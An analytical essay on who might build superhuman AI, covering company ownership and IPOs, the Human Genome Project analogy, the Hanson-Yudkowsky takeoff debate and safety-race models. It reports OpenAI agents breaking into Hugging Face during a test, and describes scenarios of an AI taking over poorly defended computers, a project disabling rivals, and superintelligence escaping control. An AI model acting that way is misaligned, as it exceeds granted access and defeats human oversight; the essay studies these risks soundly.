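# Who would build superhuman intelligence: competition, secrecy, openness and state control among AI projects

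## What would it mean for "us" to build superhuman intelligence?

Superintelligence, or superhuman intelligence, is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would be far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Several large companies in the United States and China are working towards it, and experts disagree about whether they will succeed, how soon, and with what consequences. The builder could be one secret laboratory, a handful of competing companies, a government programme or an open community of researchers. Axios' *The war to create the singularity* asked in 2017, before the present AI boom, in which country and in which lab superhuman intelligence would arise.

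Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a slightly higher standard, the most competent humans, and suggests that superintelligence might be as far above us as we are above frogs.

The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short because of a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of the research that improves AI, and the improved systems then do that research better. The rapid rise in capability that would follow is called an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI engineers. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half of the participants saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress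 would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything.

The singularity is the period of very fast, hard-to-predict change that an intelligence explosion might bring. Writers have used the word loosely, and Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* distinguishes several uses, from the disruption of a single industry to the transformation of all human life that the futurist Ray Kurzweil describes. The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own", and he stressed that nobody could predict what would follow the singularity.

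### Four claims in one pronoun

Vinge uses "we" as in "we went to the Moon", which is harmless as an idiom. But taken literally, it combines four claims: that we do the work, that we decide whether and how to do it, that we receive the benefits, and that we bear the risk. Each claim can be true of a different group of people.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is one example as of November 2026. Researchers who had left its rival OpenAI founded it in 2021 because, as WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts, they doubted that OpenAI was on a path to develop AI safely. Anthropic's staff do much of the work, but they need other companies' computers. According to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month for computing power from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, once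 SpaceX delivers all the capacity in the contract. SpaceX also has an AI division that competes with Anthropic.

Far fewer people make the decisions. When Anthropic sold shares to the public that month, it created one special share, held by Founder LLC, that carries 50.1% of all votes. Another share lets a trust appoint a majority of the board. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven founders held a little over 3% of the ordinary stock after the sale. Together they therefore own less than a quarter of that stock but control more than half of the votes.

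More people share in the benefits of building superhuman intelligence than control how it is built. Anthropic (2026) reported an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, and the company expected up to a fifth of them to go to small investors, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026). A schoolteacher can now own a share of the profits but have almost no say in how Anthropic earns them. If Rendall and colleagues are right that a race to superintelligence could end with humans losing control of their future, even people who own no shares and have never used Claude bear that risk as fully as the founders do.

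As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has pledged to balance shareholders' interests with the public good, and the trust is an attempt to tie the company's decisions to the wider public. Experts told The Korea Times that this legal structure leaves the company wide leeway in how it measures the public good. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

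OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in a June 2026 post for distributing AI broadly rather than leaving it in the hands of a few companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Distributing a product widely would partly settle who benefits, but it would not give users a vote on what the company trains next.

### Describing a project

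A project, in what follows, is an organisation, or several under one command, that trains AI systems at or near the best level in the world. Five features describe one reasonably well:

- how many rivals it has
- who owns it
- whether it is civilian or military
- how much outsiders know about it
- what it publishes

These features vary independently, although people tend to assume that private projects are competitive and closed, and public ones cooperative and open. A company can hide a system it has already trained. A government can put everything its laboratory finds on the Internet, or work in secret, as the United States did when it built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project. Outsiders may know a project's leaders, budget and timetable in detail even if it doesn't publish its results. Publication also comes in degrees, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes openness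 about source code, science, data and goals, among other things.

### The Human Genome Project and its rival

The Human Genome Project set out to determine a reference sequence of human DNA, the order of the chemical units that store our genetic information. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Japan and China carried it out between 1990 and 2003. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces how the laboratories came to give the data away. About 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda in February 1996 and agreed, according to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*, to release raw data at once, keep no privileged first use for themselves and seek no patents. The rule became daily release, though biologists then normally shared data only when they published a journal article.

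In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter set up a competing company, Celera Genomics, to sequence the genome by a faster and cheaper method. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* (Kabata and Thaldar, 2023) recounts that he planned to finish within three years, four years ahead of the public project, and to build commercial databases from the result. He offered to release data every three months. When the public scientists objected that this broke the Bermuda rules, he replied that Celera was a company and did not have to release the data at all.

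Each project had one serious rival from 1998. In response, the public project's leaders asked for more money and aimed for a rough draft by 2000 instead of a complete sequence in 2005. Governments and a British charity, the Wellcome Trust, paid for the public project, while its rival was a private company. Both were civilian, and outsiders knew a good deal about both, including their methods and timetables. They differed most sharply in what they published. The public project was open because particular people argued for openness and the main funders backed them. Public ownership doesn't explain it, since the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, had filed 337 patent applications in 1991 on gene fragments that Venter sequenced while he worked there.

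The race ended in roughly a tie. In June 2000 the US president and the British prime minister presided over a joint announcement of the two rough drafts. The public project's sequence appeared in *Nature* the following February, and Celera's appeared in *Science* a day later, with some restrictions on access. Critics claimed that Celera had used the public data to assemble its own sequence. If they were right, this was a case of spillover, in which one project's advances pass to others.

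At the Bermuda meeting, participants in the data-sharing session declared that the human genome sequence "belongs to us all". This was largely true of the benefits, since anyone with an Internet connection could read the data for free, though UNESCO's bioethics committee worried that poorer countries would gain little even from a free sequence. The work was less widely shared. In principle any country could join by opening a sequencing centre, but Kabata and Thaldar point out that the countries that did so were the most developed ones, which had the equipment and trained staff.

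Even fewer took part in the decisions. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust together funded 90% of the human sequencing, and Maxson Jones and colleagues find that adoption of the Bermuda rules depended on the influence of these two funders' administrators. Germany, Japan and France had to make exceptions to their own policies to stay in the project. Sharing biological data also creates risks to medical privacy and risks of discrimination, which can affect people who had no part in the research.

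For Celera the answers were narrower. Its staff did the work (with or without borrowed data), its management made the decisions, and its owners and paying customers stood to benefit first. If it had won outright and restricted access to the sequence, researchers everywhere would have been worse off.

So even the open, international, publicly funded project was collective mainly in that anyone could use the result. It is uncertain how far this case applies to AI. Many people can use a DNA sequence at once without taking it from one another, and a botched sequencing effort would have wasted money and time. A superintelligence might give whoever controls it power over everyone else, or escape control altogether. Giving it away on the Bermuda model could therefore have effects that giving away a genome did not.

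### Today's developers

Unlike the Human Genome Project, the leading AI developers are companies, and each has several rivals. Some release open weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. Others only sell access to models they keep on their own computers.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit dedicated to developing AI for the common good. It is now a public benefit corporation that technically remains under a nonprofit's control, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, thinks it will be ready to go public in 2027, according to *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (Reuters, 2026). xAI, which Musk founded, stopped being a separate company when SpaceX bought it in February 2026. The military entries in the table show the situation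 in July 2025, when the US Defense Department engaged four of these firms to help with national security work, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025).

| Developer | Owner | Pentagon engagement, July 2025 | What outsiders can see of its finances | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private company under a nonprofit's control | Yes | No full public accounts | Weights of a few smaller models |
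| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026; founders hold most votes | Yes | Prospectus and company filings | No weights of its Claude models |
| Google | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | Yes | Alphabet's accounts | Weights of smaller models (Gemma) |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | Yes | SpaceX's filings | Weights of some older models |
| Meta | Listed; Mark Zuckerberg holds most votes | Not among the four | Company accounts | Weights of some models |
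| Chinese open-weight developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba and others) | Private and listed companies | Not among the four | Varies by company | Weights of many models |
| Mistral AI (France) | Private company | Not among the four | Limited | Weights of many models |

Rivals are hard to count because these companies depend on one another even as they compete. Google competes with Anthropic, but *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, by Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, lists Google among the firms that bought Anthropic's shares in a private placement. SpaceX rents computing power to both Google and Anthropic. Musk sued OpenAI and lost, but OpenAI still agreed in December 2026 to keep supplying models to a SpaceX coding tool, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

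Financial disclosure also has limits. A prospectus shows investors who controls Anthropic and that it took in $16.3 billion of revenue in half a year, but this information reveals little about what an unreleased model can do.

### Whose goal is AGI?

All this assumes that AGI is a sensible goal, which some critics do not accept. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) starts from the idea that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Anyone who defines AGI is therefore also choosing what is worth building. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which ranks paid work above other kinds. Definitions based on cognitive tasks leave out physical ones, whereas a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to walk into an ordinary American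 home and make coffee. Most definitions also treat intelligence as a property of a single system rather than of a group or a society.

Critics also object that definitions of AGI come mostly from people with power over the future of AI, while those whom deployed systems are most likely to harm have little say in them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that when large corporations alone champion the story that AGI will transform everyone's life, the choice of values becomes "a question of power divorced from legitimacy". A year later, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) listed an "illusion of consensus" among the traps that AGI talk makes worse, and urged researchers to set more specific goals. Davis (2021) goes further, treating the push towards general AI as a way for the business corporation to assert itself as the seat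 of social authority.

The 2024 paper examines definitions of AGI and shows that they vary. Some come from academics, and some reject economic value as the sole measure. The ambition itself goes back at least to a 1955 proposal for a research meeting at Dartmouth College, so calling AGI an invention of a few firms is too simple. The criticism better describes the present, when a small number of companies can pay for the largest training runs and their preferences determine which version gets built.

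The danger does not depend on how superhuman intelligence is defined. The loss of control that Rendall and colleagues fear requires only machines much more capable than people. But this makes the complaint about legitimacy more pressing, because it means that more people bear the risk without any more people having a say in the decision.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest having elected representatives and citizens' assemblies work alongside experts, not putting every technical question to a referendum. They doubt that transparency would be enough, because most people who are told about a technical choice could not propose an alternative they would prefer. As a warning, they cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which lets governments comment on its summaries for policymakers but received 89% of its government reviews from developed countries.

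## Will one project pull far ahead, or will many advance together?

If today's leading AI companies stay roughly level all the way to superintelligence, several of them will build it. If one pulls far ahead, only that company will build it, and its rivals will have to accept the result like everyone else. A project's lead is the time a rival needs to reach the leading project's current capability. A large enough lead could give a project a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to dominate all its rivals combined.

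In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question in a series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden self-improvement.) Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve itself past the rest of the world, within a few weeks by Hanson's summary of his view. Hanson expected many small, shared advances that would speed up the whole economy together. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, likens Hanson's view to the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway.

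Hanson thought economic history gave reason to watch for a transition within the next century, lasting several years, after which the world economy would grow hundreds of times faster than it does now. The two men mainly disagreed about whether such growth would happen inside one project or across many.

### Yudkowsky's case for a single winner

Yudkowsky's first premise is that improvements can feed back into the process that produces them. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares spending the interest on a bond with reinvesting it. If a constant effort improves some capability y at a steady rate m, then y = mt, and growth is linear. If the improved system also does the improving, then dy/dt = my, and growth is exponential. Human technology has grown roughly exponentially even though human brains have stayed the same. Yudkowsky infers that when the mind doing the research also improves,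 the process will either stall, because each improvement fails to yield the next, or explode. A smooth rise at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he considers unlikely.

Readers of the post objected that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one. They also pointed out that humans would do all the early work, and that the AI would then need parts from the human economy for some time.

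Yudkowsky's second premise is that progress can jump. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors needs fifty years to make the improvements it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the Internet, or rents many more legally. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years would shrink to five. Each later improvement would also apply to far more hardware. He compares this to a pile of uranium, where adding more of the same metal can set off a chain reaction. He expects another jump when an AI can do AI theory as human researchers do, and could rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own code.

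Neither premise shows that only one project would benefit. For that, Yudkowsky relies on a third premise, in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, that the gains would stay where they arose. He argues that two AIs seeing an apple for the first time will each form their own concept of it and build further ideas on it, so they end up thinking in different languages. AIs with different designs would find it even harder to exchange what they had learned, let alone improvements to their code. An AI can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with a different design. AIs clever enough to adapt one another's improvements would already be able to do AI theory, and Yudkowsky thinks the explosion would have begun somewhere by then.

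He also thought that sharing among AIs would not protect people, because even if the AIs traded improvements freely, nobody could install them in a human brain.

### Hanson's case for many

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of success.

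The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a long head start with what Hanson calls the most powerful invention of the century, and their whole plan was to improve their own tools. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

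Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because better software did not speed up his engineers enough for them to soon produce another improvement of the same size. This is a fair reply, but it means that his own theory needs more than evidence that AI helps to build AI, since Engelbart's tools helped too. The help has to be strong enough, and last long enough, to outweigh everything that slows research down.

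Hanson disputed the premise about sharing in *Shared AI Wins*. He argued that new technologies first appear in a wide variety of styles and then converge on a few standards. In his view, AI designs looked incompatible in 2008 because academic visionaries were more interested in writing papers than in making real systems, while commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share sources. He thought most of an AI's power would come from its "content", meaning its many small parts and habits of attention, rather than from its basic architecture. If so, developers who share standards can all draw on a growing stock of content, and the AI sector might grow very fast without any one project leaving the others behind.

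In his closing post, *Wrapping Up*, Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million. He considered even that nowhere near enough to take over the world, so Yudkowsky's scenario would require one project to find many more such insights, or stronger ones, before anybody else did. Hanson had seen little sign of them in AI research, where he mostly found variations on a few recycled ideas.

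The most useful part of the debate today may be Hanson's early post *Friendliness Factors*, which lists what makes the best competitor in any industry much better than the second best. The gap widens when past wins help a firm to win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when firms can see what the others are doing, share standards, or need one another's products. Hanson notes that one form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry spread far more evenly, mainly, he thinks, because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input, and his whole case depends on this factor being stronger than the rest.

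In *Friendly Projects vs. Products*, Hanson suggests that if one project pulled ahead, rivals could share information, join together or buy shares in one another. Google, for example, now owns part of Anthropic. But a shareholder gets part of the winner's profits, not its model, and the shares are worth something only while the winner respects property rights.

### What a two-month lead is worth

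In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that whether one project pulls far ahead depends on how long its lead is compared with the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the transition takes days and the nearest rival is some months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If it takes decades, rivals have time to imitate, hire and spy, and several projects will probably go through the transition together. Bostrom thought transitions lasting months or years could lead to either outcome.

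Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in 2019 that even a slow transition can produce a decisive advantage. Technology may advance much faster than usual even during a transition that takes years, so a lead of ordinary length would put a project further ahead. At thirty times the usual pace, a one-year lead equals thirty years of ordinary technological progress, roughly the gap between the biplanes of 1915 and the first jet fighters.

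A small lead could become a large one if the leader's research sped up and its rival's did not. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI systems into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate, a two-month lead equals 2.5 points. If the leader then automated enough of its research to move ten times faster, it would gain 12.5 points a month while its rival continued at 1.25. After two months, the rival would have just reached the level at which the leader sped up, and the leader would be 25 points ahead, as much as the best score now gains in twenty months.

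What happens next depends on the follower. If it automates its research at the same level of capability as the leader did, it also speeds up at this point, and the gap stops growing. In the last row of the table the follower also copies, closing a fifth of the remaining gap at the end of each month. (The fifth is an illustration and not an estimate.)

| Gap in index points | Start | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
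|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Only the leader ever speeds up | 2.5 | 13.8 | 25 | 70 | 137.5 |
| The follower speeds up on reaching the leader's old level | 2.5 | 13.8 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| The same, with copying | 2.5 | 11 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

When the follower speeds up too, the lead stays at two months, but each month now brings ten times as much progress. Kokotajlo's argument describes this case well.

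Copying changes the result more than one might expect. It closes part of the gap directly, and it also takes the follower past the leader's old level within the first month, so the follower's own research speeds up earlier. The gap therefore lasts only if discoveries leak slowly compared with the new pace of research. Leaks might speed up too, since a follower can use its own AI to read papers, test rumours and reconstruct a rival's methods. But a leader that makes a year's worth of discoveries in five weeks may not get round to publishing any of them.

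### How short can the loop get?

Assuming that the leader's speed jumps tenfold and then stays constant is conservative. In Yudkowsky's scenario, it keeps rising. Toby Ord works out the conditions under which this could happen in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

Recent models of AI self-improvement mostly borrow an equation from economics, dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the AI's capability. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. When r is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential but does not stop. For example, r = ½ gives quadratic growth, which fits neither of the two outcomes Yudkowsky describes, petering out and exploding.

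In one version of the model, r = 1 + λ − β. Here λ is at most 1 and falls when extra researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Growth approaches a singularity whenever λ is larger than β.

Ord objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous, when an AI has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can start work. He calls the time this takes the generation time. It might be decades for new chip-making equipment, months for a better way of training a model, and seconds for a change to the software around it. He proves that capability can reach infinity by a definite date only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, and if the gains add up without limit. The gain per generation can be small, and can even shrink, but no gain is large enough if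 the generation time is fixed.

In an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells, any lead between AI projects, however short, becomes unlimited. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years, the project has completed infinitely many doublings. A second project on the same path, two months behind, has by then completed only four, so its computers are 16 times faster than when it began.

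Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, because the very short loops improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of things to improve. He finds it plausible that growth during an explosion would first accelerate as machines replace people in the loop, then settle into a much faster exponential because the loop cannot get any shorter, and finally level off near some ceiling. The ceiling might come from training data, the type of hardware or the design of the original AI, and it could lie well below the limits of intelligence itself.

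If two projects follow the same path through these phases, the gap between them would widen, then hold steady as a ratio, then close. During steady exponential growth, the leader's capability is greater than the follower's by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the lead time divided by the doubling time. With a two-month lead, that factor is 1.12 if capability doubles every year, 4 if it doubles every month, and about 400 if it doubles every week. The follower nears the ceiling about two months after the leader does. To gain lasting control, the leader would have to use its advantage before then, for instance by disabling the rival project.

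A project could also lead on an index without being able to dominate. Ord points out that a chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the same progress looks steady on one scale and exponential on the other. A gap of 25 points on Epoch's index could therefore be overwhelming or quite modest. The gap may also vary by field. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Ord suspects performance may plateau where no such check exists. A leader might be far ahead in mathematics and programming but only slightly ahead in diplomacy or military planning, and domination would probably require those skills too.

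### The debate after eighteen years

One of Yudkowsky's 2008 premises has held up better than some of the others. He doubted that anyone could build a system with human-like skill in a single field, such as biology research, without a general mind behind it. Today's leading models are generalists, and the same model writes code, translates and answers medical questions.

But he also described a slower path, on which an AI already uses huge amounts of hardware and researchers push it smoothly up to about average human ability. He thought this was possible but unlikely, and said it would count against his view to some degree. The history of large language models resembles this path fairly closely. The sudden gain in computing power in his example also looks less likely, because a company that already pays billions of dollars a month for computers cannot easily find 10,000 times as many. He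 ruled out the possibility that such a system would continue past the level of a very smart human without ever causing an intelligence explosion, and that prediction has not yet been settled.

Hanson was right that designs would converge. The leading systems are all large neural networks with broadly similar architectures, and their developers learn from one another's papers and hire one another's staff. Researchers who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, for example. But Hanson dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and that is much closer to what worked than he expected. He did say that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of human culture, which models do by training on a large part of the Internet. As Yudkowsky predicted, what one model has learned still can't be transferred directly into another, although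 a company can train its own model on a rival's answers.

So far the leads have been short. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the top place on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times, and the median holder kept it for about seven weeks. A rival that takes first place after seven weeks was at most seven weeks behind when the leader's model came out. This is strong evidence that no developer had a large, lasting lead in released models, but weaker evidence about unreleased ones, because developers choose when to release. Two evenly matched companies that release at different times will swap places even if neither gains on the other.

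The turnover also comes from a period when people still did most of the research, so it cannot refute a prediction about what happens once they no longer do. In an exchange about the chipmaker Intel, Yudkowsky suggested testing the strength of the feedback loop by imagining that Intel's engineers got much more computing power or lost most of what they had. If their progress sped up or slowed down tremendously, the feedback loop would be strong. If it changed only a little, something else would be driving it.

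Anthropic has published figures that come close to such a test for an AI company. In September 2026 it reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The 26% figure calls for caution because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, but the two findings are consistent. If the 26% stood for working time and Claude did all of it instantly, the rest would still take 74% as long as before, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires removing nine tenths of the time, including time spent waiting for experiments and training runs. AI was therefore helping to improve AI, but the feedback was still weak by Yudkowsky's own test. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is the best reason to think that the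 feedback may strengthen.

Experts are divided about how tight it will become. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which presents the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, finds that researchers' answers about an intelligence explosion have barely changed since 2016. Across several related questions, the median respondent gave one a substantial chance but did not expect it.

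*Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a spectrum of outcomes from one controlled superintelligence to a wide network of AIs and people, with a few national projects or a broad array of companies in between. It also discusses Comprehensive AI Services, a proposal in which many specialised systems together automate AI research and nobody builds a single superintelligent agent. This is close to the view of Hanson, who later proposed a three-year study of how a world of many AIs would probably work.

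On present evidence, the most likely outcome seems to be a few projects within months of one another. For one of them to gain a decisive advantage, its research would have to speed up enormously, its discoveries would have to leak slowly, and it would have to use its lead before the nearest rival sped up in the same way. Each of these is possible, but leads of seven weeks leave little time for all three.

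The number of competing projects could still become much smaller without a single winner. Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, and the gap grows in proportion to the delay. In the worked example without copying, a project that starts two months late ends up 25 points behind, while one that starts eight months late ends up 100 points behind, which is more than six years of progress at today's rate. Companies that now seem only slightly behind, including many developers of open-weight models, might fall out of the race in the first year of automated research, leaving two or three projects close enough to compete.

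## Does competition between projects make a catastrophe more likely?

If two or three projects are close enough to compete, each might do less safety work to save time. Competition becomes a race to the bottom when every project cuts safety work for fear of losing, even though all would have preferred a slower and safer contest. Several researchers have built mathematical models to find out when this would happen and whether rivals could stop it.

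### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and that team's s is the probability that no disaster follows.

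A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The quantity e is called "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore gains by overtaking if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can choose any safety level up to Δ/e and still win, and has no reason to choose a lower one. If Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams,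 with Δ as the gap between the top two.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If it chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to the follower, more than the 0.25 it would get by letting the leader win. So the follower would overtake, and the leader's extra caution would raise the chance of disaster to about 70%. If the gap is the same but enmity is 1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

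Armstrong and colleagues then average over all possible gaps, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, teams differ so much in capability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. The table applies their formulas to a few cases.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Disaster if each team knows only its own | Disaster if every team knows all of them |
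|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. When capabilities are public, this is because the best two teams tend to be closer together. The average gap between them is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth of μ with five. Adding teams reduces the danger only when each team knows just its own capability and μ is large, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. In the table, the reduction is less than one percentage point and occurs only where the risk is already below 5%.

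The paper's result about information attracted the most attention. The abstract states that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities, but the analysis is more qualified. It is always safest for teams to know nobody's capability, not even their own. Whether it is safer for them to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on e and μ. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. A leader that knows everyone's capability takes risks whenever its nearest rival is close. As μ grows, both situations become rarer, but the chance that every team is weak falls much faster, so when μ is large it is safer for teams to know only their own capability.

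The last column of the table is probably the most relevant one, at least for released systems, because public tests now rank the leading models soon after release. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was, but that is no longer a good description.

Nobody has measured e, μ or Δ for real AI companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. They also depend on strong assumptions: safety always slows a team down, the team with the highest score is certain to win, each team chooses its safety level only once, and teams cannot agree to stop. In practice, safety could also help a team compete if customers prefer a safer product. Later models change some of these assumptions, and not all of the conclusions still hold.

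### What luck changes

In real research, the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) keeps the trade-off between safety and speed, but a higher score makes winning more likely, not certain. The paper calls the strength of this effect decisiveness, m. In a race between two states, the first wins with probability e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where k₁ and k₂ are their scores and e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A state that scores 0.2 higher than its rival wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20.

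As m grows without limit, luck stops mattering and the leader's safety level becomes Δ/e again, as in the older model. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the follower then chooses (1 − e) times the leader's safety level. In the example with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the follower chooses a safety level of 0.2, which makes its score equal to the leader's, so the leader can't choose more safety without falling behind.

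Less decisive races are usually safer, because a state that cuts corners can't be confident of gaining much from it. Luck can also reverse the result about public and private information. In a case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, the race is more dangerous when states know everyone's capability than when they know only their own if m is above about 6, and less dangerous if m is lower, which means luck matters more. As luck increases, two rivals who know they are level quickly become more careful, since neither can secure victory by cutting corners. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. The two papers therefore reach the same result for a race without luck, but differ on whether its lesson about secrecy applies to races in general.

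It is unclear how decisive the race to superintelligence is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m, the measure of decisiveness, to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one and developers understand how resources turn into results. Language models have improved fairly predictably with more computing power and data, which suggests high decisiveness. Luck will matter more if the last step requires an idea that nobody has had yet.

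The history of the atomic bomb fits this account. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible, and in 1944 the Manhattan Project spent 0.4% of US GDP. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but he and some colleagues remained uneasy until after the first test.

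Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the missile race of the 1950s to show what happens when a state wrongly believes it is behind. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four, compared with its own 40. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, and the missile race is an example of building too many weapons rather than building them carelessly.

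In the basic version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing project can also have an accident. During a test in July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Including the loser's safety in the model therefore seems important for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states then take fewer precautions, because each state's own precautions give it only part of the protection it needs. Their chosen safety level can fall by half if neither state knows its own or the other's capability, enmity is 1, and both states contribute equally to safety.

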